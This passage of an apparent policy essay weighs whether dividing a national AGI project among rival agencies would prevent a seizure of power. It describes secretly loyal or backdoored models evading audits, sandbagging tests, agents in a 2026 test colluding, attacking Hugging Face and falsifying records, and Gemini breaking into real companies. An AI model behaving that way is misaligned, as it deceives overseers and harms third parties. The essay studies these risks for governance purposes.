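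Dividing functions would obstruct Reeves in another way. If his agency held the weights and another ran the data centres, he couldn't use the model at full scale without the other agency's help. But he could copy the weights and run them on computers elsewhere, and a modest number of copies might be enough for planning or hacking. The agency with the data centres would already have the computing power and would need only to steal a model. Dividing functions therefore protects best when the weights are very hard to copy.

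Joint approval would stop Reeves from giving an important order alone if the machines enforced the rule. A rule that existed only on paper would work only if his staff refused to obey him, and in the scenario he has replaced his staff.

### The people who build the system

A model's secret loyalty is stored in its weights, so every copy of the model has it. Suppose one agency stores the weights, another runs the data centres and a third decides who may use the model. All three could do their jobs perfectly and still put a compromised system into the armed forces. Joint approval has the same weakness, because officials will approve a model if they can see nothing wrong with it.

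Dividing the work of training would help more. Davidson and colleagues propose that one team write the rules for the model's behaviour, another write the code that turns those rules into training data, a third produce the data and a fourth train the model. Several people would review all the code. The project would also store a digital fingerprint of the finished weights in several safe places, to make any later change easy to detect. A lone insider would then control too little of the process to easily build a sophisticated loyalty into the model, although two people could still conspire to write and approve the code needed to do so.

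If copies of a single AI system do the work of all four teams, a loyalty in that system could affect every stage at once. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to stay in control of the stages even when AI can do all the work.

Two rival AGI projects could audit each other. A single national project would probably know far more than anyone else about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so only the project itself could audit its systems properly. A rival project with similar knowledge could do so too, but only with the right access. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built secret loyalties into small test models and found that outside audits mostly missed them, whereas checks of the training data caught them. If this also holds for much larger systems, each agency would have to open its training data to its rival, and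 competing agencies are usually reluctant to share anything so valuable.

### The head of government

Asad's rival forces protected Asad, the only person who could give orders to all of them. A similar arrangement for AI would protect a president from his agency heads, but it would not stop the president from seizing power.

Suppose the United States gave separate AI systems to the Defense, Energy and Justice Departments. The president would choose all three department heads, could dismiss any of them and could give them all the same order. The departments might all obey him even while competing fiercely over budgets. The Super Intelligence Force already has this structure, since its four leaders answer to the president and his chief of staff.

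Duplicate projects could make an unlawful order easier to carry out. Suppose each department head has a 30 per cent chance of obeying such an order, independently of the others. A president with one project would succeed 30 per cent of the time, but with three complete projects he would need only one willing head, and the chance of finding one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. The other two could try to stop their colleague, but the president would order them not to. Competition may also make the heads more willing to obey, just as it led some of the rival secret police forces that Greitens studied to act more harshly.

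Joint approval does much better on the same assumption, because the president needs all three heads to obey, and the chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. But he can replace those who refuse. If he eventually appoints three people who would each obey 90 per cent of the time, his chance of success rises to 73 per cent. Dividing functions has a similar weakness, and it also makes the president more important, because only he can order all the departments to combine their parts.

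An effective check on the president therefore needs rivals outside the executive branch. Davidson and colleagues recommend that legislative committees and courts oversee any centralised project, along with allied governments if possible. They would tell legislators from all major parties what the systems can do and how officials use them. They also suggest requiring the legislature's approval for appointments to and removals from the top posts, and perhaps for the most dangerous decisions.

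The American constitution makes some forms of split control difficult. The Senate already confirms senior appointments, but in 1926 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a president could dismiss a postmaster. A law that gave the Senate a veto over dismissals from an AGI project would probably meet the same objection. Congress has better-established powers over money and information. For example, it could refuse to fund a project unless congressional experts could inspect the training data, although cutting off funding would be too slow to stop a coup in progress.

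Private companies could also act as outside rivals. A president can pressure a company through contracts, regulation and emergency powers, but he can't dismiss its chief executive as he can a cabinet secretary. That is a reason to leave some capable AI systems in private hands, and Davidson and colleagues prefer partnerships with companies to nationalisation for similar reasons. They also consider executives among the people most likely to attempt a seizure, so the benefit comes from neither the president nor the companies controlling all the systems.

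Foreign governments would be harder to bring in as equals. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. The nearest competitors are therefore all subject to the same president's power. An ally could receive a copy of an American model, but the ally would not be very independent if it relied on Washington for updates and chips.

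### Officials who refuse orders

A president still needs people to carry out his orders, and they can refuse. Davidson and colleagues cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973, when Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused, and the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The two refusals didn't prevent the dismissal, but they showed everyone else that something was badly wrong. Public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he resigned the following August.

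Agencies under one president might still check him, because splitting the project would mean that more officials had to act, and any of them might refuse, resign or tell a journalist. If an unlawful plan needed 20 officials, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that none would refuse would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent.

Automation weakens the reply because a president needs fewer people, and resignations obstruct him much less if AI can take over the work the same day. If AI systems do most of the work and only three officials still have to act, the chance that none of them refuses rises to 73 per cent. In another scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with minimal checks on whether they are legal. Some officials resign, but he replaces them with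 AI and carries on.

AI could in principle make refusal more reliable. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. A system trained this way might refuse in every office at once, whereas a president can usually find some human official who will obey. But somebody has to decide what the system treats as lawful, and a president will have strong influence over systems the executive branch buys. In his 2026 national security memorandum, Trump already asks for military AI that respects the chain of command.

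Writing the rule would be hard even for people with good intentions. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law requires. An AI system may also have less information about events than a human official would, so a leader could mislead it with false reports or a legal loophole that no experienced officer would take seriously. Commanders may not want an AI system that can overrule them, because it might also refuse a lawful order in a war. Human officials will therefore probably remain a better check on a president than AI systems for some time, but splitting the project strengthens that check only while people still do essential work.

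### A reason to resist

Even against an agency head, a rival is useful only if it fights. De Bruin's research suggests that guards resist coups because the winners would probably disband them. But Hemedti's choice in Sudan shows that a commander may join a coup if he is strong enough to bargain for a share of power.

The staff of a rival AI agency might have more reason to resist than Hemedti did. A plotter who needs soldiers or engineers has a reason to treat them well after he wins, but Davidson and colleagues point out that a new ruler with capable AI could replace even his own supporters. If the rival agency's staff understand this, they will have even less reason than a palace guard to believe a plotter's promises.

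Most of the agency's power to resist would come from its AI systems, which, unlike guardsmen, have no jobs or privileges to lose. Thousands of guardsmen can each decide that the plotters threaten them, and some may fight even if their commander changes sides. An AI workforce would do what its training and command rules required. If only the agency's director could order it to oppose another agency, the plotters would need to persuade or arrest just one person. An agency meant to stop a seizure would therefore need several people who could each order it to defend itself, with narrow limits on what else they could order.

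### Independent systems

Two agencies give little more protection than one if the same cause can disable or corrupt both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Gülen's followers reportedly held posts in both the Turkish army and the police before 2013, and a shared secret loyalty could link two AI systems even more closely. Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several providers, but add that this achieves little if all the providers used the same company's AI to design their products.

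AI models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, taken by 71 models, each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time if they chose at random. They actually did so about 60 per cent of the time. In a second set, taken by 349 models, the rate was about 42 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent expected by chance.

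Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An agency that bought those two models might wrongly think it had two independent opinions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and warns about using one model to supervise another.

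These studies suggest that models from different companies share blind spots, so a plotter's trick that fools one agency's AI is more likely to fool the other's too, especially if both are very good models. The studies don't show that the models share a secret loyalty, which would be much more serious than a shared wrong answer in an exam.

Separate copies of AI systems may also find ways to work together. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test with many AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and about 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Some took risks with their own tasks to obtain information for the others. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI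 systems, and a researcher from another organisation spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

The agents all came from one developer and ran on shared infrastructure, so the incident doesn't show that rival agencies' systems would cooperate. The agents were also trying to cheat in a test, and METR found no plan to seize power. The incident does show that an organisation can intend to isolate its AI systems and fail. Agencies that want independent systems would have to separate their networks, suppliers and training data, and then keep testing whether the separation works.

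### Similar capability

Quinlivan thought a rival force should have about the same equipment as the army. A rival AI agency might manage with a somewhat weaker system if it only had to detect a plot or keep one secure network running. A large gap in capability would be more dangerous, because the stronger system might hide its activities from the weaker one or hack it.

American AI companies have stayed fairly close to one another in capability in recent years. Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests into an index of how capable AI models are. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead passed to a new model 17 times. These later leads lasted a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lasted 98 days.

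Those 17 changes exaggerate the competition a little, because Epoch counts models rather than companies. In December 2024, for example, OpenAI's o1 took the lead from OpenAI's o1-mini. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. But the leading companies do seem to have been close. In June 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, and the uncertainty in each score was more than ten points wide.

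A national project might end the competition that produced this balance. Companies hire one another's staff, read much of the same research and sell to the same customers. Government agencies working in secret would do less of this, and the president could give one of them more computing power than the others. The agencies' systems could therefore become unequal even if they started out equal.

Faster research could also turn a short lead into a large one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that, once AI can do all the work of AI research, there is a 40 per cent chance of three years' worth of progress within four months from better software alone. That would be nine times the recent pace, so a rival seven weeks behind would be missing about 63 weeks of progress at the old speed. The estimate is speculative, but a government should not assume that today's small gaps between companies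 would last.

### Enough warning

In the Syrian standoff of 1984, each side could see the other's troops in the streets. A rival agency in an AGI project might have no such warning, because an AI system can gain new abilities inside a data centre without any visible sign outside.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else has access, and perhaps never to release some of them. They warn that power could accumulate this way without outsiders noticing. Internal use also weakens the evidence from Epoch's index, which compares models mainly by release date, because a company or agency may have a much better model that it hasn't released. Stix and colleagues propose that developers tell selected government agencies what a system can do before using it internally. In a divided national project,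 each agency would have to report this to its rivals or to an outside body.

The reports would have to be hard to falsify. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a secretly loyal system could do badly in tests to hide its abilities. METR found that some agents in the July incident had falsified small parts of the records of their actions. An agency that relied only on its rival's tests and records could therefore miss a great deal.

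Even with accurate reports, people might not be able to respond fast enough. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines history at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted about 31 hours, leaving the American government much less time to consider alternatives to an attack. Faster AI advisers would help, but officials would still have to meet, understand the evidence and decide whether to believe it. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI systems automatically alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. The rival agencies could also agree in advance on which discoveries would allow them to suspend one another's work, so they wouldn't have to negotiate during the emergency.

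### How much would more agencies reduce the risk?

Simple arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on resistance and independence. Suppose any complete AGI project has a 2 per cent chance each year of being captured, meaning that somebody gains unlawful control of it. Suppose also that capturing a country's only project is enough to seize the state. The 2 per cent figure is invented, and the second assumption is pessimistic because the army or the public might still stop the seizure.

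With three independent duplicate projects, each with a 2 per cent risk of capture, the chance that somebody captures at least one is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. If the other two projects never resist, the country faces almost three times the risk it would with a single project. To bring the risk back down to 2 per cent, the rivals must defeat about 66 per cent of captures, since 5.88 × (1 − 0.66) ≈ 2. With five projects, they must defeat about 79 per cent.

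About half of all coup attempts fail, so 66 per cent is a demanding but not absurd target. If rivals defeated 90 per cent of captures, the yearly risk would fall to 0.6 per cent.

Dividing the project's functions gives much less protection if a single cause can give somebody every part at once. Suppose seizing power requires all three parts of the project, and each part has an independent 2 per cent chance of capture in a given year. The chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.02³, or 0.0008 per cent, which is 2,500 times lower than the 2 per cent chance for one undivided project. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of a shared cause that gives somebody all three parts, such as a secret loyalty in software that all the agencies use, the total risk rises to about 0.5 per cent, almost all of it from the shared cause.

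| Arrangement | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| One project | 2% |
| Three duplicate projects, and rivals never resist | 5.9% |
| Three duplicate projects, and rivals defeat 66% of captures | 2% |
| Three duplicate projects, and rivals defeat 90% of captures | 0.6% |
| Three duplicate projects, and rivals defeat 90% of captures, with a 0.5% shared cause | 1.1% |
| Three necessary parts, all independent | 0.0008% |
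| Three necessary parts, with a 0.5% shared cause | 0.5% |

Dividing functions still cuts the risk by three quarters in this example, so it may be worth doing. But adding a fourth or fifth agency would make almost no further difference, whereas halving the chance of the shared cause would halve the total risk. A government in this position should focus on finding shared suppliers and hidden flaws.

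A president who commands every agency could also cause them all to fail together. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that he tries to seize unlawful power and all the agencies obey him, the yearly risk is at least 1 per cent, however many agencies there are. Only officials who refuse his orders, or rivals he doesn't command, can reduce it.

The 2 per cent figure would probably change too. Three projects might each have fewer good security staff than one large project, which would make each easier to capture. But a plotter might not try to capture one project if he expected the other two to stop him. Nobody has data showing which effect is larger.

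### Fighting between agencies

Rivals willing to resist a seizure of power may also be willing to fight. De Bruin found that rival security forces make a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war, and rival agencies with powerful AI could create the same danger in a country that has never had a coup.

Davidson and colleagues mention that a leading AI project could sabotage its rivals, though they don't discuss a war between agencies. The project might hack its rivals' training runs or, with enough skill, make their models secretly loyal to it. This would be risky unless the government supported it or nobody could trace it. If it succeeded, the rivals would still look like a safeguard, but their models would serve the project they were supposed to check.

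Fear of sabotage could start a conflict even if neither agency wanted to seize power. Suppose an agency values continued peace at 100, winning a fight at 70 because of the damage, and losing at 0. Striking first wins 80 per cent of the time, so it is worth 56. If the rival strikes first, the agency wins only 20 per cent of the time, which is worth 14. Let *r* be the chance that the rival is about to strike. Waiting is then worth 100(1 − *r*) + 14*r*, so striking first is better once *r* is above about 51 per cent. A greater advantage from striking first lowers this threshold, so less suspicion is enough to start a conflict. If the side that strikes first wins 95 per cent of the time, the threshold is about 35 per cent.

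Hacking may favour the attacker in this way, because the attacker has to exploit a weakness before the target finds and repairs it. Speed would make things worse. Singh argues that soldiers in a coup usually hesitate to use heavy force. AI systems may not hesitate unless their developers train them to. An agency could also mistake an accident for an attack. If one agency's AI systems began probing a rival's network without permission, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, the rival might reasonably think somebody had ordered it.

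Such a conflict might do less harm than a tank battle in a capital city if each side only disabled the other's computers. It would be much more dangerous if the agencies also controlled armed robots, or if hospitals and power stations depended on the same systems. Keeping weapons away from the agencies that run the AI would reduce this danger, and so would giving each agency tools to defend its own network but not to attack the others. An agency with no means of attack would be less able to use force to stop a seizure of power, but it could still detect one, warn the public and refuse to help.

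The most dangerous time might be when the government tried to merge the agencies again. An agency head who waited would lose control of his AI system, so he would have the same reason to fight as Hemedti had in Sudan.

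## What split control would cost in competence and safety

Splitting a national AGI project could make it slower and more accident-prone, even if nobody tried to seize power. How much depends mainly on what the government divides. Three complete projects would each have less compute and fewer good engineers than a single one, while requiring several officials to approve a model's release would not affect the engineering. No government has run a divided AGI project, so any estimate of these effects has to be inferred from armies, nuclear weapons and today's AI companies.

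### Which military problems would recur

Talmadge describes rulers who feared coups and stopped officers from comparing reports, so units learned nothing from each other's mistakes. The same restriction would hurt AI research, because much of what a team learns is which methods fail. If one agency wastes a month on a bad training method without reporting it, its rival may repeat the mistake. Secrecy rules alone could cause this in duplicate projects, and Greitens's work on rival secret police suggests that competition would make it worse.

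Dividing functions would instead block communication between the people who write the software and the people who run the machines. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and some of them break. The two groups then have to find the fault together. If they work for different agencies on different classified networks, a repair that takes hours today might take days. Quinlivan thought rival forces did most harm when a commander tried to use them together, and a project with divided functions would need its agencies to work together every day.

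Duplicate projects would also divide the staff. If only six people in the country can rescue a failing training run, three projects would get two each. The agencies could hire more people, but hurried hiring is risky. After the attacks of September 2001, regulators ordered American nuclear power plants to add guards. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, cites interviews suggesting that some plants overworked their guards, trained new ones for less time and checked their backgrounds less carefully (*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, 2004). An AI agency that hired in the same way could give a spy access to the weights.

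A president could put a loyal but incompetent director in charge of a project whether or not it was split. Rivalry might still encourage such appointments if each agency tried to convince the president that it was the most loyal. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, warns that organisations which constantly stress their own staff's loyalty may assume that traitors exist only in other institutions. It gives the example of Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, who was killed by two of her Sikh bodyguards in October 1984. Her security unit had kept its Sikh bodyguards after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists earlier that year.

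Joint approval would slow an AGI project too, but the harm would depend on how many decisions needed signatures. Suppose three officials review each request in turn and take two days each. Six days would hardly matter for a major release that happens four times a year. The same rule would severely hold back a team that wanted to run 200 experiments a year, unless the officials signed requests without reading them.

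### How much time would divided compute cost?

Duplicate projects would have to share the available compute, and we can estimate the delay from how fast training runs have been growing. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts growth at about five times a year for the models that use the most compute. A project with half the compute falls behind by the time this growth takes to double it. If compute grows *g* times a year and the government splits it into *k* equal parts, the delay in months is

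12 × ln *k* / ln *g*.

If compute grows fivefold a year, a project with half the compute would be delayed by about 5 months, and one with a third by about 8. This assumes that progress depends only on compute, and the delays change a lot with the growth rate.

| Yearly growth | Basis | Delay if halved | Delay if divided by three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | Training compute of the largest models | 5 months | 8 months |
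| 3 times | OpenAI's planned compute spending, 2025 to 2026 | 8 months | 12 months |
| 1.55 times | Upper limit for most leading models after GPT-4 | 19 months | 30 months |

The middle row uses Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Computing power usually gets cheaper each year, so OpenAI's compute probably grew faster than its spending, which would make the true delay shorter.

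The bottom row comes from a note in which Epoch AI observes that most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Those models were far better than GPT-4, and since their compute had grown so little, most of the improvement must have come from better methods. A smaller project can find better methods too, so it would be wrong to conclude that a project with half the compute would fall 19 months behind, and even the 5-month estimate may be too high. Several teams may also try a wider range of ideas than one large team would.

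The estimate may also be too low, because it ignores the division of staff. In addition, once AI systems do much of the research, a project with less compute will be able to run fewer AI researchers, so its delay may grow over time.

It also leaves out repeated experiments, which may matter more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training of models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. The share for final training was about 12 per cent at Z.ai and 23 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Three agencies that hid their results from one another would therefore repeat much of the most expensive work. They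 could avoid this by sharing results, but then an error or a sabotaged method in one project could spread to all three.

A government could instead build one main project and a much smaller rival that learns from it. Giving the rival a tenth of the compute would delay the main project by only about 0.8 months at the five-times growth rate. Denain and Wu expect companies behind the frontier to skip many costly experiments because others have already found what works. Their evidence is inconclusive, since MiniMax spent a larger share on final training, as this idea predicts, but Z.ai didn't. The rival would also be weaker than the main project and might inherit its flaws, so it would be more useful for inspecting the main project than for resisting a seizure of power.

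These delays are relative to a single merged project. American companies already divide the country's best chips among themselves, and they have still stayed ahead of Chinese companies on Epoch AI's index. Splitting a national project into three would therefore give up most of the speed gained by merging the companies, but it wouldn't necessarily put the United States behind China.

### Racing between agencies

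Agencies that compete to build AGI first may cut back on safety work. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar weigh this danger against those of merging projects. They accept that several projects would probably race more than a single project would. But teams inside a single project can race as well, and regulation can restrain competing projects. Competition can even improve safety if developers scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or win customers by selling safer products.

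These benefits would probably be weaker among government agencies. An agency might classify its safety research instead of publishing it, and it would have no customers who could leave for a safer product. It would still have a strong reason to expose a rival's mistakes.

On the other hand, a government can change the prize. Suppose two agencies can each test a model carefully or rush it, and the first to finish gets a budget worth 100 to its director. If both test carefully, each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. An agency that rushes while the other is careful wins for certain, but every rushed model adds a risk of an accident that costs each agency 20 on average. The results for each choice are then:

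| | Rival tests carefully | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Agency tests carefully | 50 | −20 |
| Agency rushes | 80 | 10 |

Each agency does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and each ends up with 10 instead of 50. If the president guaranteed each agency a budget worth 50 regardless of who finished first, rushing would only add the risk of an accident, and both would test carefully. A president who didn't want the agencies to race could do this, but private companies can't easily escape a race the same way because customers decide who gets the money.

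He might want them to race because of China. A country with a large lead can afford to slow down, and Forethought notes that combining all Western compute in one project could lengthen the American lead. But the merger might also prompt China to combine its own compute or try harder to steal American model weights, and the added bureaucracy could slow the project down. If leaders had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would also find it politically harder to pause at a dangerous moment.

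If the United States divided a national AGI project among three agencies, it could lose much of the speed that made the project attractive, while China would probably still see a state programme to build AGI and respond to it. China's reaction is a matter of speculation, but its leaders would have little reason to find three agencies less threatening than one.

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether merging projects would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be bad, mainly because it concentrates power. However, the separate projects they had in mind were private companies with different owners. Agencies that answer to the same president would disperse power much less, so their conclusion only weakly supports splitting a state project.

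### More weights to steal

Three complete projects would have at least three sets of valuable weights. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 14 per cent. Forethought gives reasons why a single project might be less safe than that comparison implies. It could afford better security, but it would be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it harder and earlier. It would still have many employees and buildings to protect. If its yearly risk were 10 per cent instead of 5, most of its advantage would disappear.

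A thief who stole from the merged project would get the best model in the country, while one who stole from one of three agencies might get a model several months behind the best. This would make little difference if the thief were a small criminal group, because either model might be dangerous.

Dividing functions between agencies would still leave the weights open to theft. Chips can't run a model without its weights, so the agency that keeps them would have to send them to the data centres in some form. Encryption can protect the weights in transit and make them harder to copy once they arrive, but the agency that runs the data centres would still be a good target. The transfers would also give spies something new to intercept.

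### Warnings and emergencies

The engineers who work on a model will probably be the first to notice a dangerous ability in it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a government project that would require them to report their findings to a board, an audit team and a separate group that estimates risk. They would report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing effort, and whenever a model showed a listed ability.

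In a divided project, the agencies would have to agree on when to repeat their tests for dangerous abilities. The AI companies hadn't agreed when Hastings-Woodhouse wrote. OpenAI had the most cautious rule, which was to repeat its tests whenever effective compute (a measure that counts better methods as well as more chips) doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. If three agencies chose rules as different as these, one could find a dangerous ability months before another tested for it.

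A shared channel can carry urgent warnings quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, which the American government set up in 1959 to alert the president and other top officials to urgent threats. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. According to a 1979 account, any official could write a message, but only the National Security Agency could send it. The system worked across many agencies, so dividing control doesn't have to slow warnings. But those agencies were reporting on foreign threats, and an agency might be less eager to report that its own model had nearly escaped, especially to a rival competing for the same budget.

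Somebody must be able to stop the work quickly. If three officials have to agree to a pause and each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable within the hour, the chance of reaching all three is about 73 per cent. If any one of them can order a pause, the chance of reaching at least one is 99.9 per cent. A safer form of joint approval would therefore require every official's consent to start a dangerous activity but let any one of them stop it. This would cause some unnecessary pauses, and an agency head could use the power to obstruct a rival. Requiring an outside board to review every pause within a few days would limit that abuse.

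### Why adding safeguards can backfire

After September 2001, Americans wanted more guards at nuclear sites. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan, warned that adding security forces could make the sites less secure. Sagan gave three reasons: a common-mode failure might disable every safeguard at once, guards might relax because others are on duty, and managers might take bigger risks because they have a backup.

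Sagan explains common-mode failure with aircraft engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the first stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the first. He assumes that 40 per cent of engine failures disable all the other engines. If each engine has a 1 per cent chance of failing (an invented figure, far too high for a real engine), a plane with one engine loses all power 1 per cent of the time. A second engine cuts this to 0.8 per cent. A third raises it to 1.2 per cent, because the added risk of fire outweighs the benefit of another spare.

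Duplicate AGI projects would resemble the engines if one agency's accident could harm everyone. If a model escaped from one agency and copied itself across the internet, other agencies' precautions with their own models wouldn't contain it. Extra agencies help more with mistakes that stay local, such as when one team misses a flaw that another can still find.

Sagan's second danger, shirking, arises with guards but not with engines, because guards know about one another. In his example, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If an attack succeeds only when every guard fails, a force of *n* guards who are each effective with probability *e* stops it with probability 1 − (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*. The force is then 84 per cent effective with two guards, 83 per cent with three and useless with six.

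Bunn replied that this collapse depends on the arithmetic Sagan chose. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, three guards are about 90 per cent effective, and the force never becomes useless. If the reduction is only 5 per cent, a larger force becomes almost perfectly effective. There is no public data on which version is right. Bunn also argues that larger forces may perform better because guards who expect to win are more likely to stay and fight, and because a site with enough people can require two of them to be present for any dangerous task, which prevents a traitor from doing it alone.

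An AI agency could shirk because it assumes its rival will catch whatever it misses. The two-person rule is a good argument for having more people, but they could all work in the same agency. Three small agencies might each find it harder to spare a second person than one large agency would.

Sagan illustrates the third danger with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened two rubber seals in a rocket. Managers at Thiokol, which made the rocket, at first wanted to postpone the launch. According to Sagan, they changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that a second seal was there to hold if the first one leaked, but the cold had weakened both. The official inquiry instead emphasised pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA had gradually come to treat known faults as acceptable. Sagan's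 explanation is plausible but not settled. If he is right, an agency might release a model it had doubts about sooner because a second agency was due to inspect it.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three dangers on a computer. Only common-mode failure, in the form of traitors among the guards, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the effect of traitors. Bolder behaviour did not reduce security by itself, but it left the system with little margin for error. Security reached the desired level when managers expanded their ability to supervise as they hired more guards. The simulation can't show how real guards behave, and its main result partly follows from assuming that traitors become more common when supervision doesn't keep up. It does suggest that a government adding AI agencies should expand vetting and inspection at the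 same rate.

Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought an earlier article in the same journal, which Ghaffarzadegan identifies as Sagan's, had exaggerated the dangers of redundancy. Yellman distinguishes between failures that spread from one part to another and failures of several parts that share an outside cause. The two kinds need different remedies. Physical barriers can stop an engine fire from spreading, but they don't help if a mechanic has put the wrong fuel in every tank.

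### Four companies and one contractor

In 2026, problems at several AI companies had the same outside cause. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all hired Irregular, an Israeli start-up, to test whether their models could hack computer systems. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Irregular set up the test environment incorrectly, which gave the models access to the internet.

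During a test in May, Google's Gemini had to obtain information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. It guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In two other runs, it searched for the name online, found other companies' login details in public files and used them to enter those companies' systems. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes a Google executive who said the model stopped in all three cases. Irregular said the breaches the companies disclosed were part of the same issue. Accounts differ on whether this includes OpenAI's, since TechRadar's *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing* connects only the Anthropic and Meta incidents with Google's.

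The companies had separate owners, staff and models, and competed fiercely, but this didn't protect them from a mistake by a shared contractor. Government agencies would probably share contractors too, since few firms can test advanced AI and even fewer have security clearances. A government that wanted independent tests would have to pay more than one tester and check that the testers didn't use the same software.

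Sharing a contractor did have one advantage, because Irregular could warn every company at about the same time once it understood the problem. It says it did so in late July. The public learned much more slowly. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the companies disclosed their breaches separately, with Google last. Google disclosed its breaches on 18 September, having earlier thought it didn't need to make them public because they had caused no harm. An agency could easily reason the same way and leave other agencies, or Congress, without a useful warning.

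### When rivals find each other's mistakes

Rivals have a reason to look for faults that a project's own staff would rather ignore. Forethought argues that a merged project would remove the outsiders best able to expose misconduct, because few others would have the technical skill or the motive.

American nuclear forces provide some evidence. The country can deliver nuclear weapons by bomber, land-based missile and submarine. Cato Institute (2013) traces this arrangement to competition between the armed services, and argues that the strategic reasons for having all three came later. The Navy and the Air Force publicly criticised each other's weapons until their rivalry faded in the 1960s, after which officials presumably heard less about each system's weaknesses.

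The rivalry was also expensive. Cato, a think tank that favours smaller government, estimated that a smaller force based only on submarines would save about $20 billion a year. Some of that saving would come from having fewer weapons rather than from ending duplication, but the estimate still shows how rival agencies can each acquire a costly programme that nobody later manages to cancel. Three agencies with their own AI systems might be equally hard to merge, even if the duplication no longer served any purpose.

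A second AI model is a useful but unreliable check on the first. The models that Kim and colleagues compared often made the same mistake, but not always, and when two models give different answers, at least one is wrong. The breaches in Irregular's tests may be another example. TechRadar reports that Gemini, unlike the other companies' models, stopped once it had identified the systems it had entered as real. If that is correct, running several models through the same faulty test revealed a difference in behaviour that a single project might have missed.

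A single project can arrange some of this for itself. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each approach to AI safety its own team, because nobody yet knows which approach will work, and having the teams meet regularly to compare results. This would produce a variety of ideas without duplicating the whole project. It wouldn't produce independent critics, though, because the same director would decide every team's budget and promotions.

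### The second weapons laboratory

The United States deliberately had two laboratories design nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, had built the first atomic bombs. In September 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence lobbied for it. Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos's leaders objected that a second laboratory would divide the scarce supply of scientists.

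The first results supported the objectors. Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, before Livermore could contribute anything. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, produced far less energy than planned, and the first left much of the tower that held it standing.

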